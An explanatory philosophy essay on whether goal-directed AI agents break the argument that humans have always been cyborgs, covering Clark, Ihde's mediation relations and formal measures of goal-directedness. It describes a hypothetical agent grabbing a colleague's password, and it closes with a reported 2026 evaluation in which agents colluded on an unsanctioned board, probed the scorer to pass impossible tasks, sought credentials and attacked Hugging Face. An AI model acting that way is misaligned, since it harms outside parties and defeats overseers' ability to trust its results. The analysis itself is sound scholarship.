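# Do goal-directed AI agents break the argument that humans have always been cyborgs?

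## Cyborgs, mediation and AI agents: the background

Many philosophers of technology hold that human beings have never existed apart from their tools. People see through lenses, remember through writing and calculate with numerals. The slogan for this view is that humans have always been cyborgs, part organism and part machine. The continuity thesis extends the view to artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that AI continues the long human dependence on technology, as one more tool through which people perceive, think and act, and is not a new kind of thing separate from humanity.

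Spectacles are a good example for the thesis that humans have always been cyborgs. A short-sighted woman rarely notices her lenses after a few days of wearing them, and they do nothing when she takes them off. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps toward an objective, using software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Suppose the same woman asks one to find out why her company's website keeps crashing and to repair it, and then goes to bed. While she sleeps, the agent reads the server's logs, changes some code, runs a test that fails and tries a different change. By morning it has taken several hundred actions, and she has seen none of them. The discontinuity objection is that AI agents with objectives of their own differ in kind from earlier technologies, so an argument based on spectacles does not apply to them.

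### From astronauts to everyone

The word "cyborg" comes from space medicine. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, argued that it made more sense to alter an astronaut's body than to carry an earthly environment into space. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. They proposed joining the body to devices that would extend its self-regulation, the unconscious processes that keep temperature or blood pressure steady. A "cyborg" was the organism and the devices working together as one self-regulating system.

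Much of the paper is about drugs and pumps. In one example, a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure, a controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference sets the dose of a drug. The pump already existed, and the paper includes a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin. Clynes and Kline wanted these systems to run without anyone's attention. They thought a man who had to keep adjusting machines just to stay alive would be a slave to them, and that the cyborg's purpose was to leave him free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel."

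So the first cyborg already included machinery that worked while the astronaut slept, because Clynes and Kline expected to keep the astronaut in something like hibernation on flights of a year or more. They also assumed that people would work out the right reference values beforehand. In one case they took control away from the astronaut altogether. An astronaut having a psychotic episode might refuse medication, so they thought a crewmate or a controller on earth should be able to trigger the injection.

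*Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of terms for human–machine hybrids, compares the cyborg with "man-computer symbiosis", the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider's phrase from the same year for a close partnership between a human and a computer. Clynes and Kline thought of the human and machine as one system, while Licklider thought of them as two parties working together. People still confuse the two ideas when they talk about AI.

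Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist and historian of science, described everyone as a cyborg. Haraway (2016), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, a reprint of an essay from 1985, defines the cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism and declares that by the late twentieth century "we are all chimeras". Haraway offers this as an ironic political myth that challenges the borders Western thought has drawn between human and animal, between organism and machine, and between the physical and the non-physical. The passage on the second border matters most for the question of AI agents. Haraway writes that older machines were "not self-moving, self-designing, autonomous", and that to think otherwise was paranoid, but adds, "Now we are not so sure." Haraway therefore ties the cyborg condition to the late twentieth century, when machines had become unusually lively, and does not claim in this passage that humans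 have *always* been cyborgs.

The claim that humans have "always" been cyborgs is much clearer in the work of Andy Clark, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, starts by noting that he has no silicon chips, implants or pacemaker, and doesn't even wear glasses. He still counts himself a cyborg, because human thinking runs through brain and tools together. Take long multiplication. Few people can work out 667 × 999 in their heads, but with pen and paper they can break it into small steps that a brain handles easily, 9 times 7, then 9 times 6, storing each result on the page. In his view, the whole loop of brain, hand and paper solves the problem. He thinks this habit is as old as speech and traces it from counting and writing through print to digital media.

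Clark included software agents in his account of the extended mind early on. First Things' review of his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* quotes a sentence that lists "coevolving software agents" with texts and PCs among the things into which the mind has seeped. His 2000 essay describes devices that continually tailor themselves to their user, and argues that the line between tool and user then becomes flimsy. He has since extended the view to systems that generate text and images. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) presents building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature.

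### Intentionality and mediation

Clark asks where thinking happens. The other main source of the continuity thesis is phenomenology, which starts from experience. This philosophical tradition, founded by Edmund Husserl around 1900, studies experience as people live it. Its central idea is intentionality, which means directedness. A person always sees something, such as a bus, or thinks about something, such as the rent. Intentionality is much broader than intending to do something. A man who glances up at a noise has no plan, but his hearing is directed at the noise.

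Don Ihde, an American philosopher, brought technology into this picture, founding postphenomenology, the school that studies how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, dates its beginning to 1979. Earlier philosophers had often written about technology as a single force acting on modern life. Postphenomenologists distrust that habit, and *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* lists a preference for concrete technologies over abstract generalizations as one of the school's defining traits. They would rather write about the telephone, or better still, a particular use of it.

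Phenomenologists say that consciousness is always consciousness *of* something. Ihde claims that a technology can be not only the object of consciousness but also part of the "of", meaning part of the way in which a person is conscious of something else. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Book 1 Ironic Technics Book 2 Postphenomenology and Technoscience* quotes the passage where he makes this claim.

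Mediation is the way a technology shapes how people perceive and act, and how the world appears to them. It always involves some loss. A telescope shows mountains on the moon but cuts out the surrounding night sky. A telephone brings a distant friend close, but only as a voice. Ihde (2020) argues that a perfectly transparent device, one that changed nothing, would be useless, and concludes that no technology in use is neutral. The work cited, *Tekniklerin Fenomenolojisi*, is a Turkish translation of the central chapter of his 1990 book *Technology and the Lifeworld*.

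Two further claims characterize the school. The first is that the person and the world as experienced both take shape through mediation. According to FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, neither is finished beforehand, with a device merely passing signals between them. The second is that technologies have no essence apart from their use, which Ihde calls multistability. For example, inventors developed early typewriters and telephones as aids for people who were blind or hard of hearing, but other users soon found different uses for them. Multistability makes the discontinuity objection awkward to state in postphenomenological terms, because a claim that agents differ in kind sounds like a claim about what they are, regardless of who uses them or how.

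### Ihde's four relations

Ihde's best-known contribution is a short list of the ways in which people relate to technologies. The starting formula has three terms:

I – technology – world

The variations come from brackets, which show what belongs together in the experience, and from an arrow, which shows where the person's attention goes. The versions below follow the Twente text, which writes "human" instead of "I".

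In an **embodiment relation** the technology joins the person, and the two together face the world:

(human – technology) → world

Spectacles are the standard example. The wearer looks through them and mostly stops noticing them, but can always attend to their weight on the nose. Ihde adds that embodiment takes learning. An experienced driver parking in a tight space feels the distance to the kerb more than she sees it, as if her body extended to the bumper.

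In a **hermeneutic relation** (the word comes from the Greek for interpreting) the technology joins the world, and the person reads it:

human → (technology – world)

Someone in a warm kitchen who sees minus five on the outdoor thermometer knows that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. They are relying on the number, and they can't tell from the number alone if the thermometer is broken.

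An **alterity relation** is Ihde's name for dealing with a technology as something like another being, a "quasi-other", while the rest of the world recedes:

human → technology (world)

The everyday example is getting money from a cash machine. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (Pavanini, 2024) uses a child's doll. Ihde uses a spinning top, which moves unpredictably once a child has set it going and seems to have a life of its own. A video game adds a contest that either the player or the machine can win.

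Ihde uses "quasi-other" because he thinks technological otherness is more than that of a mere object but less than that of an animal or a person. He compares a spirited horse with a sports car. Both give their rider or driver speed and power, but only the horse will refuse a drunk person's command to run into a wall. In 1990 he already regarded talk of computer "intelligence" in human terms as a sophisticated form of anthropomorphism. Later writers dispute whether "quasi-other" is still a strong enough term for AI agents.

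A **background relation** leaves the technology out of attention altogether:

human (technology / world)

A refrigerator hums in the kitchen all day, and the household notices the hum mainly when it stops. The refrigerator shapes the setting in which people do other things.

A person can have several of these relations with the same object within an hour. A phone is part of an embodiment relation during a call, a hermeneutic relation when its owner checks a map, and a background relation when it buzzes during dinner. Other philosophers have extended the list, most influentially Peter-Paul Verbeek, who added relations for implants and for devices that have their own directedness.

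### What an AI agent is

An AI agent in late 2026 is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. On its own, a language model returns one answer and stops. To make an agent, engineers use ordinary software to run the model in a loop. The software gives the model an objective, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a next step, such as a command to open a file, search the web or run a program. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop runs for minutes or many hours, until the model's output indicates that the job is finished, the budget runs out or a person steps in. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, agents also keep notes in files and reread them later, as a kind of memory. Many agents work with others. One may divide a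 job among dozens more, each running its own loop, and then most of what an agent writes goes to other agents and never reaches a human reader.

The user usually gives an AI agent a goal and leaves the steps open. If she tells it to stop a website from crashing, the agent chooses to read logs and run tests as it works. It may also choose a step that she would have forbidden if she had been watching.

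Ihde's notation easily covers parts of that night. At eleven the woman is typing to the agent, which looks like an alterity relation. At seven she reads its report, which is a hermeneutic relation. For the hours in between, the closest category is the background relation, which would group the agent with a refrigerator running overnight.

The question is whether the cyborg argument still holds when the technology pursues an objective by itself. Pavanini reports Ihde's view that every human community makes and uses artefacts, however simple. Someone who raises the discontinuity objection can accept this and still dispute that the argument extends to AI agents. Philosophers developed the argument using lenses, thermometers, and pen and paper, which all involve a person looking, reading or writing, whereas an agent continues to take steps toward its objective when nobody is there.

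## The argument that AI continues an old human condition

Philosophers rarely set out the cyborg argument from beginning to end. One supplies the history, another the biology, and readers tend to draw the conclusion about AI for themselves. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. Humans have always lived with technologies.
2. These technologies helped to form human perception, thought and agency.
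3. AI is a technology that mediates in this way.
4. So AI continues the human condition.
5. So AI is not an outside party facing humanity.
6. So the fear of losing control to AI rests on a false picture.

Pavanini defends steps 1 to 4 and comes close to step 5 by rejecting the idea that humans and technology started out separate. He does not take step 6. He warns that technology's part in making humans is no reason to welcome every new device, and he counts mass unemployment and pervasive profiling among the dangers of AI.

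Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, had already argued for the last two steps in 1958. He wrote that the robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He observed that an educated man would never credit the figures in a painting with an inner life and a good or ill will, yet the same man talks about machines that threaten humanity as if they had souls and a separate existence.

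### Three meanings of "always"

Ihde's view that every human community makes and uses artefacts is a claim about history. In passages from 1990 that Pavanini quotes, Ihde still imagines humans without technology, but only in an isolated, protected and stable garden, and he calls the exercise "quasi-mythic". Pavanini thinks even the garden is impossible, and asks how its inhabitants caught the fish and cracked the nuts that Ihde has them eating. He also cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who argues that humans could not survive on raw food alone.

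Pavanini's objection is a good one, but the claim about history does not depend on the garden. That claim establishes only step 1, however. Humans have always lived with lice too, and that is no reason to think lice helped to form human thought.

The postphenomenological claim that person and world take shape through mediation is about experience. On Pavanini's reading, Verbeek goes further than Ihde. Ihde observes that people are always found with technologies and should be studied together with them, while Verbeek holds that there is no "human" or "world" outside mediation.

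Clark's version focuses on how tools shape thinking over a whole childhood, more than on how they affect perception while in use. He calls inventions such as writing "mindware upgrades" because he thinks each changed how human minds work as well as what they could store. He draws on the researchers Steve Quartz and Terry Sejnowski, who hold that experience builds new circuits in the growing cortex as well as tuning old ones. Human children have a long, protected period of learning, so their brains develop around whatever words, numerals and devices they find. Tools and culture are therefore "as much determiners of our nature as products of it." Clark grants that some biological difference, perhaps a small one, must have let humans start building such surroundings, but he considers it largely unresolved what that difference was.

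*From computers to cultivation*, a 2014 article on evolutionary psychology, describes a case that makes step 2 easier to believe. Some devices turn visual information into sound or touch, which lets blind people explore surroundings they cannot see. These devices change what a person can perceive, not only how quickly she can do what she could already do.

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk make the boldest claim, which is about evolution. They argue that technology helped make humans what they are, in their bodies as well as in their experience. Pavanini groups their views as "constitutive technicity". Stiegler thinks of artefacts as a form of memory held outside brains and genes. Tools, paintings and monuments preserve what one generation learned, and the next generation takes it up. He also describes an "artificial selection", in which survival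 comes to depend partly on skill with tools. Sloterdijk calls a similar process self-domestication. Like farm animals, humans live in a sheltered environment that changes which individuals do well, but humans built the shelter themselves.

Pavanini uses chipped flints to show how this could work. Early toolmakers injured their fingers and produced many defective tools. In groups that kept making them, those who were better at chipping stone were more likely to have children, who inherited the aptitude along with the habit. The group then relied more on stone tools, which strengthened the selection for this aptitude. Toolmaking also appears to predate humans. The oldest stone tools he cites, from West Turkana in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, while the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.8 million years ago.

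The evidence for this kind of shaping is good for stone tools and cooking, but weaker for recent inventions. Pavanini suggests that books also gave a selective advantage that changed human brains. But few people could read until the last couple of centuries, and although reading does change the brain, each person acquires most of those changes by learning to read from scratch.

AI cannot have helped to form humans in the evolutionary sense, because selection takes many generations and the public has had chatbots like ChatGPT for about four years. Anyone who supports step 2 with flints and step 3 with chatbots therefore uses "form" in two senses. Clark's version avoids this problem, because a child who grows up with an AI tutor could come to think differently within ten years. His version is a better basis for the continuity thesis, even though the flint example is more impressive.

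### Wounded pride

Many people see AI as an intruder, which is odd if it belongs to such an old pattern. Pavanini attributes their reaction to pride. He starts from Sigmund Freud's idea that science had insulted humanity three times: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and psychoanalysts denied that the conscious self was in charge.

Later writers added machines to the list. The historian Bruce Mazlish did so in 1967, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Mazlish thought one "discontinuity" remained, between humans and machines, and that it too would soon disappear. In 1992, Gerhard Vollmer, a German philosopher and physicist, ended his own list of insults with AI.

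Pavanini argues that this latest insult hurts only people who imagine humans as originally separate from technology, independent of it and superior to it. To them, a machine that writes or reasons has taken something that belonged to humans alone. People who think tools helped produce human intelligence have lost nothing. In their view, AI helps shape human thinking, as writing did, rather than copying it from outside.

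Simondon had suspected something similar. *Introduction to Simondon* quotes his description of contemporary culture as a "system of defence against technics".

Pavanini's example of the wounded attitude is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a pause in AI experiments. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". His diagnosis of hurt feelings is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the letter. Vanity might explain why people resent a machine that outsmarts them, but they can object to being replaced by one without being vain. Similarly, people who have accepted Darwin's view that humans are animals, which also hurt human pride, still avoid dangerous animals.

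Mazlish and Pavanini also connect humans and machines in different ways. Mazlish thought the two were so alike that the distinction between them had almost disappeared. Pavanini's claim is about dependence, and a person can depend on bread without resembling it. Likeness is no reason to worry less about controlling machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, saw no essential difference between a man's intentional movements and a torpedo following its target. He had little pride in human uniqueness, but in 1960, as Hong reports, he still warned that with a machine that learns, people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

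### What counts as a technology

Steps 1 and 3 both use the word "technology", and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both. Martin Ritter complains in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* that postphenomenologists never define it. The omission fits their distrust of abstract generalizations, but they still study telescopes and not clouds, and Ritter asks how they decide what counts as a technology.

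Ihde comes closest to an answer with multistability, his view that use makes a technology what it is. Taken literally, this would make an ox pulling a plough a technology. Ihde is unlikely to have intended this, since he took care to distinguish a horse from a sports car.

Other writers define technology even more broadly. Clark's list of cognitive technologies begins with speech, which is not an artefact. Sloterdijk's "anthropotechnics", the techniques by which people work on themselves, range from body painting to social insurance. A definition this broad makes it easy to defend the claim that humans have always had technology. But speech, a flint and a pension scheme have little in common except that people use them, so putting AI agents in the same class shows only that people use them too.

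She would learn more from a narrower class. Suppose "technology" covers only artefacts through which people perceive or act, such as spectacles and hammers. An agent that works through the night may or may not belong in that class, so step 3 would need an argument that it does.

Ritter's distinction between two claims helps the continuity thesis. The first is that some artefact mediates every experience, which he doubts anyone would dare to claim. The second is that technology *fundamentally* mediates experience. He argues that humans have experienced the world differently since the invention of the telescope, and that presumably includes people who have never looked through one. A technology can change the framework of someone's life even when she isn't using it.

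The woman whose agent repairs her website overnight is asleep, so she perceives nothing through the agent. But after a year of this, she may come to see a broken website as something that will be fixed by morning, and never learn to read a server log. In that sense the agent does mediate her world, and step 3 still holds.

Ritter agrees with critics who think postphenomenology takes the autonomy of technology too lightly. He sees a sign of this in the school's diagrams, where every relation begins with a person relating to something and no arrow runs from the world to the technology or from the technology to the human.

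### If everyone is a cyborg

The word "cyborg" has become almost as broad as "technology". In *Cyborg-Technology Relations*, Earle and Shew (2024) have some sympathy for Clark's view that humans have always been cyborgs, but they reject it. They reserve the word for people whose bodies contain, or fundamentally rely on, a technology without which significant bodily functions would be impossible. This includes people with pacemakers, wheelchairs or hearing aids, and people who take medication for depression, but not someone who wears a warm coat in a cold country.

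That definition doesn't exclude as many people as Earle and Shew would like, because if Wrangham is right about raw food, everyone's digestion relies on fire. Their better criterion is what happens when the device is absent. They quote the poet Jillian Weise, who lives alone and has had a stalker. She doesn't feel safe on crutches, so she waits until the last moment before sleep to take off her artificial leg. Her relation to the leg still shapes her evening after she takes it off, in a way that few people's relation to a coat does.

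A defender of the continuity thesis could drop the word "cyborg" without weakening the argument, since none of the six steps uses it. Two other points in the article are harder to set aside. One is that mediation doesn't fit even all the older devices. Earle and Shew object that a pacemaker is part of what its wearer is, rather than something between the wearer and the world, as spectacles are. So "in this way" in step 3 already covers at least two different relations, even without AI.

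The other point is about dependence. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a Dexcom glucose monitor, which has a small needle under the skin and sends readings to a phone. The company's servers, which also handle the data, malfunctioned over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2019, and alarms for low blood sugar failed to sound. Some parents woke on Saturday to find their children's blood sugar had fallen dangerously low in the night. Earle and Shew add that people who started on the monitor young may not know how to manage well without it.

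Neither Dexcom nor its customers wanted the outage, but in other cases a company's interests diverge from its users'. Earle and Shew quote the bioethicist Lisa Iezzoni on the two firms, both owned by private equity, that dominate the American wheelchair market. In Iezzoni's account, they cut technicians' hours and stocks of parts to raise profits, and wheelchair users wait longer for repairs. A wheelchair is about as close to its user as a technology can get without surgery, yet the user still depends on a company with different aims.

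### Whether AI shapes thinking as writing did

Supporters of step 3 often compare AI with writing. *Reshaping Perception Through Technology* (2026) begins its account of language models with the ancient Greeks' distrust of writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates fears that writing will weaken memory and complains that a text lacks the living context of a conversation. He also remarks that written words seem to understand their subject, but only repeat themselves when questioned.

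The parallel works well for memory but less well for the other complaint, because a chatbot answers questions and an agent can look up what it does not know.

*The extended hollowed mind*, a December 2025 article on AI in education, accepts the comparison of AI with calculators and search engines when people hand over a fixed procedure or the retrieval of a fact. According to the article, the comparison misleads when they hand over "integrative reasoning", the work of drawing material together, building an argument and judging it. In Clark's example of long multiplication, the page stores the intermediate results, but the person still multiplies 9 by 7. Someone who gives a whole essay question to a language model may do none of the steps.

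In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) respond with a new category, "midtended", for some work with generative AI. It falls between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes, which bring outside things into a person's thinking. Their need for a new word suggests that AI does not fit comfortably among the older examples.

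These objections do not refute step 3. If students who hand their reasoning to a language model become worse at reasoning, then AI has shaped how they think. This would fit Stiegler's view that every technology can take away the abilities it helps to create. But the objections do weaken the idea that AI shapes people the way pen and paper do, by giving them smaller steps to carry out themselves.

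Step 4 follows if it claims only that AI belongs to a long history of tools changing human thinking. But that history can include sudden breaks. Clark calls the human habit of building cognitive tools "one large jump or discontinuity in human cognitive evolution." He thinks a few small biological changes may have set it off, and that the result put humans on the far side of a "precipitous cliff". If small changes could have such a large effect once, AI's origin in earlier tools is no evidence that its effects will be gradual.

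### The missing premise in step 5

Even if we grant steps 1 to 4, step 5 does not follow, because "outside" can mean two things. One is about where AI comes from, and in that sense AI is not outside humanity. People designed it, trained it largely on other people's writing, and run it in buildings that people built. Hardly anyone who worries about AI denies this.

"Outside" can also describe a party whose ends may conflict with those of the people it deals with, as a rival firm's do. Only this meaning has any bearing on losing control, and step 6 depends on it. To get there from step 4, the argument needs another premise:

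*Whatever helps to form us cannot also be a party with ends of its own.*

As stated, the premise is false. Parents shape their children more deeply than any device does, and parents have goals of their own. Sloterdijk's comparison with domestication supplies another counterexample. Herders have shaped the bodies and temperaments of cattle over thousands of years for their own purposes, including beef production.

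A defender can narrow the premise to technologies, so that parents and herders no longer count against it. Flints, spectacles and books all fit the narrower version because they have no ends of any kind. This has nothing to do with their part in forming humans, since a flint that nobody ever picked up has no ends either. So the long record of harmless tools cannot settle whether the premise holds for a machine that might have ends.

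Simondon had a more specific reason for denying that machines are separate from people. He thought that culture wrongly treats the machine as a closed block, when no machine is "an absolute unit". In his view, the most advanced machines were open to one another and to people, and a group of them required a human being to be permanently present. That was a fair description of a factory in 1958, but it does not fit a team of AI agents working while the person who gave them the job is asleep.

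A defender of step 5 can still answer that such an agent has no goals of its own, only its user's goals, passed from one machine to the next. That may be right, but defending it requires an account of what having a goal involves, which evidence about flints or writing can't supply.

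## What it means for an AI agent to have goals of its own

Someone who denies that an AI agent has goals of its own could be denying any of four things:

1. *Self-correction.* The system's behaviour corrects itself toward some end.
2. *Choice of means.* The system works out how to reach an end that someone else has set.
3. *Unrequested instrumental goals.* On the way to that end, the system starts to pursue something that nobody asked for, because it helps.
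4. *Ungiven final goals.* The system pursues something for its own sake, and nobody gave it that goal.

A thermostat corrects itself and does nothing else on the list. It switches the heating on when the room drops below 20 degrees and off when it is warm enough. A chess program also chooses the means to its end. Its programmers set that end, checkmate, but usually can't predict its next move. It may give up its queen to win ten moves later. An observer could credit it with instrumental goals, such as controlling the centre of the board, but these are all part of playing chess well, which is what its programmers wanted.

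A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, is a harder case. Suppose a company sets one to get as many clicks as possible. Critics have suggested that it can get more clicks by nudging people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The system has an instrumental goal that nobody requested if it changes its users *because* this brings in clicks, but not if the change is only a side effect.

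The agent that repairs a website overnight chooses means at every step, and it could also form instrumental goals that its user never requested. If it kept running into locked files, for example, it might try to get a colleague's password. The line between a means and an instrumental goal is blurry, but getting a password is closer to a goal than reading a log is, because it takes several steps and the password has uses beyond the repair. People worry about cases in which the user would have refused if the agent had asked. It is much less clear whether any current agent has a final goal that it wasn't given.

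Disputes about "autonomous" AI often blur these differences. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, borrows a distinction between operational autonomy, which is doing set tasks without help, and behavioural autonomy, which includes following self-imposed goals. The distinction is useful, but the stolen password doesn't clearly fit either category, because the agent set itself the goal of getting the password only to complete a task that somebody gave it.

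### Purpose as feedback and as prediction

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to make purpose scientifically respectable. Many scientists distrusted the concept because it seemed to let a future event, the goal, cause a present one. The three men proposed that a machine behaves purposefully, in the strict sense, when it is controlled by negative feedback. The machine measures how far it is from the goal, and the size of that error determines its next movement. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though people made it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving toward any final state.

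This definition captures self-correction, but even a thermostat meets it, as does the pump that Clynes and Kline wanted to put inside astronauts.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could predict a strong chess program's moves by tracing its code, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can rule out most of its possible moves. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether such a system really wants anything.

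MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. Imagine a family of model mice that all want the cheese and differ only in how good they are at getting it. Apart from its level of success, each model mouse behaves as randomly as possible, so that the model assumes nothing else about the real one. The next step is to pick the model that best predicts the real mouse and ask how much better it does than guessing. For a single decision, the formula comes to this:

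goal-directedness = average of [log *p* − log (1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of available moves, and *p* is the probability that the best model assigned to the move the mouse made. The logarithms are natural. With several decisions, the total is the sum of the terms for each decision.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that direction a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the average of log *p* is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to be moving at random.

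A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on what the researcher decides to look at. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text, because almost any predictable system looks perfectly directed at its own output. The score can also be misleadingly low if the researcher overlooks what the system is actually pursuing.

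One of their experiments shows how a search for an agent's goals can find one that nobody set. They took the best route across a small grid to a goal area, and enlarged that area from one square to four. As the task got easier, reaching the area became weaker evidence of aiming at it, and the score fell. But when they had a computer search for whatever goal best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so the program seemed to be aiming for those squares alone. Nobody had given it that goal, and there is little reason to think it had one. An observer who finds a surprising goal in an AI agent could be making the same mistake.

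### What the agent would do if the world were different

Prediction also makes it too easy to find goals in things that have none. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe affects the water just as one would expect if it wanted to stop the flow. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that a system's actual behaviour is not enough to show that it is an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

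"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30, so it goes right. If the cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this and switches direction, its choice depended on where the cheese was. If the mouse slipped three times out of four, a clever mouse would aim away from the cheese.

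The method can also separate a final goal from an instrumental one. The mouse cares where it ends up only because that determines whether it gets the cheese. If we changed the setup so that its position made no difference to whether it ate, it should stop adjusting to the state of the ice. If it kept adjusting, then being in a certain place would be a final goal.

A thermostat does badly on this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the temperature dropped below 20 degrees, and would leave it on as the room got colder. The same feedback would now take the thermostat further from its target. So in normal use a thermostat has a purpose by the 1943 definition but is not an agent by the causal one. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat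 together with its design process does count as an agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

They took the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful actions. The training process would adapt to a changed world, but the finished system would not, because it no longer learns.

Unlike the thermostat, a typical AI agent can stop using a method that no longer works, even though its language model is also frozen during the task. Suppose the command for restarting the website's server has changed and now takes the site offline for an hour. The agent runs the command, finds that the site is down, looks up the command and stops using it. It might also read about the change beforehand and never run the command. The numbers inside the model were fixed by training months ago and stay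 the same, but the agent's choices change because the loop adds each result to the record that the model works from.

A strict reader could object that the agent's rule, "given this record, do that", never changed. The objection is fair, since Kenton and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on which variables the description includes. But it applies to people too. A driver whose brakes fail reaches for the handbrake, and she may have been disposed to do that all along. In practice, the agent differs from a thermostat because it copes with changes its makers never heard about, whereas a thermostat's makers have to adapt it themselves. A chess program that searches ahead falls in between, because it would play differently if someone gave it a new rule for bishops but doesn't respond to anything off the board.

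The test is most useful for the recommender system. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, had earlier proposed with others that engineers could solve the problem of extreme views by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. *Discovering Agents* finds that if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system would still be adapting to its own influence on people, which is the sign of an instrumental goal rather than a side effect.

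None of these definitions mentions where a goal came from, so an agent working faithfully for its user could pass the causal test just as well as an agent with a purpose of its own.

### Denials that language models are agents

Some philosophers think all this sets the bar far too low. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent but an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks. They draw on theories that tie the mind to the living body, and they give three reasons. A language model is not the product of its own activity, which does not directly affect it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. And it is not fully the source of its interactions with the world, since it waits for a prompt.

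They describe the extensions that turn language models into agent-like systems, but they judge the language model itself. Running the model in a loop with tools weakens some of their reasons more than others, especially the point that it waits for a prompt. The woman with the broken website sends one message, and the agent initiates all of the several hundred actions that follow.

The claim that an AI system's activity does not affect the system is also weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent rereads its own notes, so its earlier actions affect its later ones. It still doesn't produce or maintain itself as a living thing does. A company pays for the electricity and replaces broken servers, and the agent would not detect it if the company stopped.

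The loop doesn't resolve the complaint about norms and goals. The objective comes from the user, and the model's general tendencies come from training. If having goals of one's own requires creating one's own standards of success, as an animal arguably does by having to stay alive, then no current agent qualifies. This only rules out final goals that nobody gave the agent, and an agent without such goals could still choose means that nobody foresaw. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably not object to this conclusion. They also criticise people who dismiss language models as simple statistics, because doing so hides real risks.

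Other critics focus more on the people behind the machine than on the machine itself. Inês Hipólito (2026), a philosopher at Macquarie University, argues that the label "Agentic AI" gives institutions a kind of immunity, because it presents the statistical model as the actor and obscures the people who designed, prompted and deployed it. In Hipólito's account, those people remain responsible.

The warning is sound and applies to most news reports about AI agents. "An AI hacked a company" leaves out who switched the agent on, what they asked for and which safeguards they had turned off. But the warning is about responsibility, and an agent can have goals in any of the four senses while the humans remain to blame. Employers, for example, are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though the employees have aims of their own.

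### What agents did in 2026

The largest case began on 8 July, when the AI company OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of target software through a particular weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and an outside researcher to examine the records at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data that had nothing to do with the task.

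METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the primary motive for about 60. About 30 others were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Two-thirds were also interested more broadly in gaining access to shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping their peers.

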